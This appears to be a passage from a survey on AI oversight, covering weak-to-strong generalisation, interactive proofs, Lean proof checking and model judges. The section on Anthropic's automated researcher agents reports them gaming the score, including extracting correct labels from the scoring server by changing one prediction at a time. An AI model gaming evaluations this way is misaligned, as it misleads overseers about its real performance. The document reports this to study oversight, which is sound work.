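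Studies of models' internal activity haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs but not how it represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. Both could be right, since a model might acquire some new methods while still representing arithmetic errors as before.

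Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving a problem the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. This standard is very demanding because a language model usually gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Training that raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two would not meet this standard, even though it creates a new ability for any practical purpose.

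Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts. A user with an answer key or a good set of tests might do as well with 256 attempts from the base model as with the trained model, but a user who can't check answers and can ask only once is much better off with the trained model.

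## Learning from a weaker teacher

Bootstrapped training depends on a verifier. Many tasks have no reliable verifier, and the only labels come from a person or model less able than the model being trained. A strong student can still learn from these labels, and it sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

### The original experiments

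OpenAI researchers introduced the idea in December 2023. They expected future AI systems to produce work that people can't evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. No such system existed to experiment on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. For each task, they followed three steps:

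1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. This model was the teacher.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

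The best score is the one from step 3. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. It is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, and 1 if the flawed labels work as well as correct ones.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest teachers.

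The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result for oversight, because companies train assistants by rewarding the replies that a reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models without better methods.

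Some changes to the training method helped, though none worked on every task. One was to reward the student for making confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but the method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. In reward modelling, it also helped to train the student on the conversations first, without the ratings.

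### Why a student need not copy its teacher's mistakes

The student may not learn the teacher's mistakes, even though training rewards it for matching the teacher's labels, right or wrong. To see why, suppose there are 100 groups of similar yes-or-no questions, and every question in a group has the same right answer. The teacher is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes fall at random within each group. The student can recognise the groups but has to give the same answer to every question in a group.

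If the student sees 25 labels per group, it matches the most labels by giving the majority answer. The majority is right if at least 13 of the 25 labels are right, which happens in about 98% of groups. The student therefore scores about 98%, although 30% of its labels were wrong. With only five labels per group, it would score 84%. A student that instead copied the label of the most similar question it had seen would be right only 70% of the time.

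Now suppose the teacher is always right on 70 of the groups and always wrong on the other 30. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the majority label is wrong in those 30 groups, so the student also scores 70%, however many labels it gets. Systematic errors in a verifier do the same kind of damage.

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes by constructing labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the mistakes came from a teacher that used only some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce them exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the teacher.

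Real teachers fell in between. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer. When the student was much larger than its teacher, it often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

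### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

In the example, the student improves exactly where it disagrees with its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this for tasks where the answers are numbers:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

Each quantity is an average squared difference. For the first teacher, suppose "yes" is 1, "no" is 0, and the student can answer with any number in between and has plenty of labels. The teacher's error is 0.30, because it is off by 1 on 30% of questions. The student fits the labels best by answering 0.7 where the truth is 1 and 0.3 where it is 0, so it is off by 0.3 on every question and its error is 0.09. Its disagreement with the teacher is 0.21, which equals the teacher's error minus the student's.

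The proof is geometric and treats each possible way of answering all the questions as a point. The ways that the student can learn form a region, and training takes the student to the point in that region nearest to the teacher. The theorem assumes that the truth also lies in the region and that the region is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The angle at the student's point between the lines to the teacher and to the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would stay in the region and bring the student closer to the teacher, but the student is already as close as it can get. In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two, which gives the inequality.

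Disagreement is a good sign only if these assumptions roughly hold. A student that can't represent the truth may disagree with its teacher because of its own mistakes. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels, with extra error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows. Convexity holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but developers often adjust every layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and partly relaxed the convexity assumption by considering mixtures of several student models.

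*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) looks instead at how the teacher's mistakes are distributed. One of its examples is a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" positive. A student that only counts words can match the rule perfectly by learning those two words, and then it is no better than the rule. A student that already represents the meaning of sentences will tend to treat this review like "a horrible waste of two hours", which the rule labels correctly, so copying the mistake would mean getting similar reviews wrong too.

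Lang and colleagues turned this into two conditions. Wrongly labelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student must usually give neighbouring examples the same answer. If similar conditions hold for texts with neither word, the student can do well on those too. The first condition fails for the teacher that is always wrong on 30 groups, because every neighbour of a wrongly labelled question is also wrongly labelled. Lang and colleagues found evidence that the condition holds in some real data, though their experiments were limited in scope.

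### How far a student can get ahead

Other researchers have studied simpler models in which they can calculate the size of the improvement. One is the *random feature network*, which has two layers. The first is set at random and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the weight given to each of its outputs. A wider network is stronger. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a wide student can outperform a narrow teacher without pretraining, but only up to a limit.

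Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed this limit in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, and a teacher with an error of 0.5 a student with 0.25. For some tasks, the student's error shrinks roughly as the square of the teacher's.

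To improve on the teacher, the student has to stop training at the right time. It learns the broad patterns in the teacher's answers first, and the finer details, which are mostly the teacher's mistakes, much later. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. When the truth contains both broad and fine patterns, there may be no good time to stop, and the improvement is smaller.

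The square limit applies to teachers whose only weakness is their size. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, considered teachers that also learn from limited, noisy data, and asked how quickly errors fall as the data grow. If the teacher's settings are the best possible, the student's error can't fall at a faster rate than the teacher's. If the settings are poor, the student's error can fall at a faster rate, and in some cases it falls at the best possible rate while the teacher's never approaches zero. Some students that appear to surpass their teachers may therefore be correcting for the teachers' bad training.

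Even a student with the same capacity and training method as its teacher can outperform it if it sees the right number of the teacher's labels, as Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Too few labels don't contain enough information, and too many can pass on the teacher's errors. They cite a large study of distillation in language models that found the same pattern, with the student's advantage disappearing as it saw more of the teacher's labels. In the example with 100 groups, more labels never hurt, because the student couldn't fit individual labels, but real students often can.

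### Claude agents work on the problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The teacher and student were both Qwen models, with half a billion and four billion parameters respectively. The task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

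Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

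Several of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust:

- One looked inside the student for a pattern of activity that separated better replies from worse ones, and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. It then adjusted the student until its preferences were confident and stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. Its PGR was 0.93.
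- Another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, combined this with the student's preference before training, and repeated the calculation as the student improved. Its PGR was 0.78.
- A third estimated the epiplexity of each example from how much the student's error on it fell during training, and put less trust in labels from which the student learned little. Its PGR was 0.62.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that agents not assigned different starting points soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed workflow also hurt their performance.

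The researchers then tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human score. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker there.

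A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested here the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues think it failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model to choose between two replies immediately, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

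The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

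Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so even those that did not cheat were in effect choosing methods by their test-set scores. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably somewhat inflated, and the result on mathematics is better evidence that the best method works.

### Whether the ability was already there

A common objection is that the teacher only draws out what the student learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues largely agree, and describe their aim as eliciting what the strong model already knows. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports an experiment in which the student was well ahead of its teacher from the start. The teacher averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests, while the student scored 79.4% before this training. The student scored 86.0% after training on the teacher's labels,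 and 87.0% when trained on correct labels instead. Its performance gap recovered (PGR), as Burns and colleagues define it, was therefore 78% before training and 97% after training on the teacher's labels. So a high PGR doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher's labels helped much.

The objection doesn't cover every case, since Medvedev and colleagues' students outperformed their teachers without pretraining. Pretraining can also give a student only part of the knowledge it needs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which pretraining narrows down where the relevant feature lies but doesn't identify it. The weak teacher's labels then let the student find the feature with far fewer examples than it would need without pretraining.

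An overseer may only need to draw out abilities that the stronger model already has. A model that can write complicated code probably has much of the knowledge needed to tell whether the code does what the user asked, and the overseer has to get it to use that knowledge honestly. But these experiments may make this look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had probably read discussions of similar tasks during pretraining. Abilities that a model develops in other ways, such as through training on verified rewards, could be harder to draw out. In one encouraging test, newer image models that had learned without any labels recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap when an old image classifier taught them.

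### Mistakes the student can predict

Larger language models seem to have difficulty copying the mistakes of small ones. Human mistakes may be easier to copy, because language models learn from human writing and are already good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues simulated an extreme case by including the teacher's answer in each question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the reward for confidence, from about 0.8 to 0.05.

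The student may also have picked up the same misconceptions as its human teachers. Their labels would then match its mistakes and fail to reveal them, and rewarding confidence could strengthen the wrong answers the student already favours. Nobody has measured how closely the errors of human overseers would match those of a superhuman model, so the PGR between two language models is a poor forecast of what human teachers could achieve.

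### The missing answer key

All these experiments used correct labels, which a real overseer of superhuman systems would lack. Burns and colleagues used them to train the teachers, calculate the PGR and compare methods during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. In Anthropic's study, agents far more capable than either Qwen model received a score based on correct labels each time they submitted predictions. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, but again measured success with existing benchmarks.

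An overseer can measure how much a student disagrees with its teacher without any correct labels, but Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this is not enough to tell whether the student has improved. They constructed two situations in which the questions, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are identical, but the correct answers differ. Learning from a given teacher helps in one and does harm in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. They also showed that a teacher's accuracy does not reliably predict the student's. In another pair of situations, the teachers all have an average squared error of 5, while the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the teachers' largest mistakes.

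A limited number of correct labels can resolve the uncertainty, and Li and Cai found that the number needed to choose between teachers doesn't grow with the complexity of the student. The labels may not have to come from the task itself. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a different set of questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answers were right. They kept only the labels that the network rated most likely to be right. A student trained on those labels scored 87.1% on the five multiple-choice tests, about the same as one trained on correct labels. But the network's predictions became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. An overseer who trains such a network on tasks that people can check, and then relies on it for tasks that they can't,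 may face a similar change.

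## When checking is easier than making, and when it is not

An overseer that doesn't know the correct answer may still be able to check a proposed one if whoever produced it also supplies evidence that makes checking easy. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which questions allow this.

### Certificates

Suppose someone asks whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. With 50 countries there are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign the colours, and finding one that works may take a very long time. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each border once. The colouring is a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that makes a correct answer quick to check.

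The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions that have short certificates for "yes". A question belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x*:

the answer is yes ⇔ there is a string *w*, no longer than p(|x|), for which V(x, w) accepts

Here |x| is the length of the input and *w* is the certificate. *V* must also finish in a number of steps polynomial in |x|. Polynomials such as n² or n³ eventually grow far more slowly than 3ⁿ, the number of ways to colour *n* countries with three colours.

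The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and answer the question itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions that aren't in P, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

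The definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes". If three colours aren't enough, there may be no evidence shorter than a record of a huge failed search. Similarly, an input that breaks into a program proves that the program is insecure, since anyone can test it, but there is usually no short proof that no such input exists.

Everyday examples of easy checking often blur this difference. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists Sudoku puzzles alongside a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write although anyone can quickly tell whether it works. Checking a completed Sudoku grid against the rules fully establishes that it is correct, but clicking through a website doesn't reveal whether it leaks passwords.

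### Questioning an untrusted prover

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed in the 1980s that a checker can do more if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability, and a dishonest one must have only a small probability of convincing it of a false claim, whatever strategy it uses.

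A protocol for comparing graphs shows how this can work. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose six people each have two friends in the group. The friendships could form a ring of six or two separate triangles, and no relabelling turns one into the other. This is easy to see with six people, but some pairs of large graphs are very hard to tell apart.

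A relabelling certifies that two graphs are isomorphic. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a prover to show that they are *not*:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph it came from.
4. If the prover is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise it starts again with a new coin toss and a new relabelling.

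If the graphs really are different, a prover with unlimited power always gives the right answer. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so it carries no information about the coin. However powerful the prover is, it can only guess. A false claim therefore survives *k* rounds with probability

(1/2)ᵏ

which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. The verifier becomes almost certain that the graphs differ without ever being able to tell them apart itself. It does have to keep the coin secret, since a prover that could see the coin would pass every round.

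In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved exactly how far this method extends:

IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a modest number of moves. Writing out a winning strategy could take far too much space, because it must include a reply to everything the opponent might do.

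Shamir's proof translates the question into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the prover gives a false polynomial of degree 10 and the verifier picks one of a million points at random, the false polynomial has at most a 10 in a million chance of giving the right value there. If the values differ, the prover has to defend a new false claim about a simpler polynomial, and this continues until the verifier can do the remaining calculation itself.

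The theorem covers only questions that can be stated exactly, so it doesn't help with whether a pension plan is good. It also assumes a prover that can work out the answers. A system that is merely very capable might be right about something and still be unable to prove it this way. The verifier also has to carry out every step correctly, which people don't reliably do.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time and rejects a claim after a single failure, a true claim passes 20 checks only 82% of the time.

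One of their examples is an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need about 920 checks for a 99% chance of finding it, so going through all 200 in order would be quicker. The graph protocol catches false claims quickly because they fail half the time in every round, whereas a schedule with one conflict is wrong in only one place. Shamir's polynomials solve this problem by restating the question so that a single error changes the values almost everywhere, but nobody knows how to do the same for an ordinary plan or report.

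Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult test questions, with language models as both prover and verifier. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

### Proof checkers and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics offers the best current example of a weak checker that can verify the work of a much stronger producer. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. *The State of Lean*, by Lean's chief architect Leo de Moura (2026), describes its small trusted *kernel*, the part of the program that decides whether each step follows the rules of logic. Other programs can check the same proof independently. The kernel doesn't need any talent for mathematics, because the producer has already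 done the hard work of finding the proof and writing out its steps.

In October 2026 Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in the proof language Lean in 24 days.

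Translating the proof exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were serious enough that Axiom had to depart noticeably from the articles. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved another way. Human experts had relied on these articles for decades, so the kernel was a stricter checker than they were, even though it has no group theory built in.

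Checking a proof this large takes powerful hardware. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

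The kernel can also have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that Lean accepted only because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but according to the release notes in Lean (2026), Kumar had found a different bug in nanoda and could write proofs that exploited both. A second checker therefore makes errors less likely, but someone looking for bugs may still get past both.

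### Whether the theorem says what was meant

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this *specification risk* and leave that check to the human.

Buzzard illustrates the risk with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. He writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile without errors. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept the proof.

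Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which AI also wrote. These include the definitions of all 26 *sporadic groups*, the exceptions that fit into none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, no proof would exist. But this evidence doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If "sporadic group" accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial.

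The proof checker still saves a lot of work. A mathematician who wants to know what Axiom proved has to read only one line in every 7,700, and those lines contain definitions rather than arguments.

Some readers don't check even that much. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists other things to confirm, including that the computer actually checked the file with the main theorem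 and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, since an author could otherwise assume the theorem as an axiom.

### Wentworth's argument and Christiano's defence

Mathematicians can at least say exactly what they want to prove. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that most tasks aren't like this, and that checking the work is often no easier than doing it. He points out that the problems considered in P versus NP all have easy checks by definition, so it is less impressive that checking is easier than finding among them. Elsewhere, checking can be harder than finding. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

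In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth believes that most of the things in his house, from the refrigerator to the desk chair, have flaws that he didn't notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator best served his long-term values, he couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

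In other cases, a failure is obvious but who caused it isn't. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is bad. The product gets only one launch, which fails. Even afterwards, the worker who made the backup connector can't tell whether it was to blame. Wentworth also describes a customer who hires a contractor to write part of an app. Software can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but Wentworth thinks writing the specification would take the customer at least as much work as writing the program.

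He expects the same trouble when people delegate AI safety research to AI, because they won't know what to pay attention to and will miss important flaws in the work. He still thinks delegation has a significant chance of succeeding, but he wouldn't count on it.

Paul Christiano, who developed some of the best-known proposals for overseeing AI, thinks that checking is easier than making in almost every field. For example, it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a new computer chip than to design it. He also thinks that borderline cases matter less than Wentworth suggests. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one. If he asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one he receives will, he can send it back. An overseer then only has to recognise some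 of the good answers, and can reject any answer it is unsure about.

Wentworth replied that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, he argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if making an error carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either.

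Christiano and Wentworth come closest to agreement on security. Christiano accepts that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because a defender has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden a hole. But he thinks it is usually easy to confirm a hole once somebody points it out, so one AI could search for flaws in another's work and show them to a person. Debate, a proposed training method, relies on this. Christiano looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth doubts that this proves much, since people are unlikely to notice the cases that would count against it.

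An old mistake in mathematics supports both of them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Heawood's map was easy to check, as Christiano would expect, but finding it took eleven years. Finding one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others.

Part of the dispute is about what each side is claiming. One defender of Christiano's view objected that a refrigerator's hidden flaw is relevant only if it would be easier to build a better refrigerator than to notice the flaw. That is a fair reply if the question is whether checking is easier than making, but an overseer needs to be able to do the checking itself. A task can be a thousand times harder to do than to check and still be too hard for a particular overseer to check. Christiano's policy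 of sending unclear work back also depends on the overseer realising that it doesn't understand, and Kempe's readers thought they understood his flawed proof.

### Sorting tasks

For any task, it helps to know whether there is a certificate, whether anyone can observe the outcome, how long the outcome takes to appear, and whether mistakes can be undone.

| Task | Certificate | Outcome to observe | Time until it appears | Can mistakes be undone? |
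|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | The factors | Not needed | None | Yes |
| Proving an exactly stated theorem | A formal proof | Not needed | None | Yes |
| Redesigning a web page | None | What visitors do | Days | Yes |
| Keeping software free of security holes | Rarely | Break-ins, if anyone notices them | Days to years | Not after private data leak |
| Building one part of Wentworth's product | None | Success or failure of the whole product | Until launch | No |
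| Choosing a research project | None | Results of the chosen project only | Months or years | Partly, but the time is lost |
| Writing a thirty-year pension plan | None | One saver's retirement | Decades | Less and less as the years pass |

An overseer can be far weaker than the producer if the work comes with a certificate the overseer can check. Without a certificate, an overseer can do nearly as well when results come quickly and can be reversed, because it can try several versions and keep the best without understanding why it works. Delay is a bigger problem when the overseer has to approve the next piece of work before seeing the result of the last. If a mistake would also be permanent, the overseer has to judge the work by reading it beforehand.

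Such judgements are unreliable. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites research in which people's or models' preferences between ideas often reversed after someone carried them out. It also describes how researchers used past outcomes to improve future judgements. At points in long tasks where an AI agent could have gone in either of two directions, they used the recorded outcome to label the better one. A model trained to make such choices then advised another model, whose success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. This method requires tasks that finish soon enough for someone to record the outcome.

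### How well models judge

When an answer has no certificate and its outcome won't be known in time, developers increasingly use a language model to judge it. Several results suggest that such a judge becomes less useful as the model it judges gets stronger.

Dorner and colleagues (2024) considered an evaluator measuring a model's accuracy with a few true labels and many verdicts from a judge. The evaluator can use the true labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

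Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The most useful judge with that accuracy would reject every wrong answer, along with an equal number of right ones. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, the evaluator would still need 556 true labels for an estimate as precise as 1,000 labels would give without a judge. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

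labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²

Here ρ² is 0.44. A judge that approved everything could also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would save no labels.

The theorem is about measuring a model's average accuracy. It doesn't rule out using a weak judge to improve a model through training, which needs only a verifier that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Halving the cost of labels for measurement is still worthwhile, but a company most wants to measure its newest model, for which it is least likely to have a more accurate judge.

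Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder for verifiers to detect. Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang, found this in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in language. A strong model's wrong answer may contain one bad step in an otherwise sound argument, which is harder to spot than the obvious blunder a weak model might make. In a 2026 study of long programming tasks that Zhang also cites, the gap in verification grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. Judges can still do well when the problem is blatant. Another study found that language models were good at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming tests.

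AI safety research is a particularly important case, because companies hope to automate it and much of it has no quick outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

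Even the experts found this hard, agreeing with one another on an estimated 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when only revised scores in which researchers felt strongly confident were counted. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

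The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it.

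Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at carrying out tasks on their own, but both scored near chance at choosing between proposals. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested had an easier job, because the bad behaviours they were trying to reduce were already measurable.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which people agree because they had no better source of right answers, and an overseer of AI research would often have no better source either.

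## When the overseer's ability is the binding limit

An overseer that does little better than chance may lack ability, but it may also lack evidence, time or clear instructions. A factor is a *binding limit* if improving it alone would improve the result. To test whether an overseer's ability is the binding limit, we would give a more able overseer the same evidence, time and instructions and see whether the results improve.

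The overseer's ability is sometimes the binding limit. When Plesner and colleagues had language models judge programs during training, the larger judge led to much better results than the smaller one, most likely because it was more capable.

### Other limits

The same method can test for other limits, by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible limit | What to change while the rest stays the same |
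|---|---|
| Ability | Use a more able overseer |
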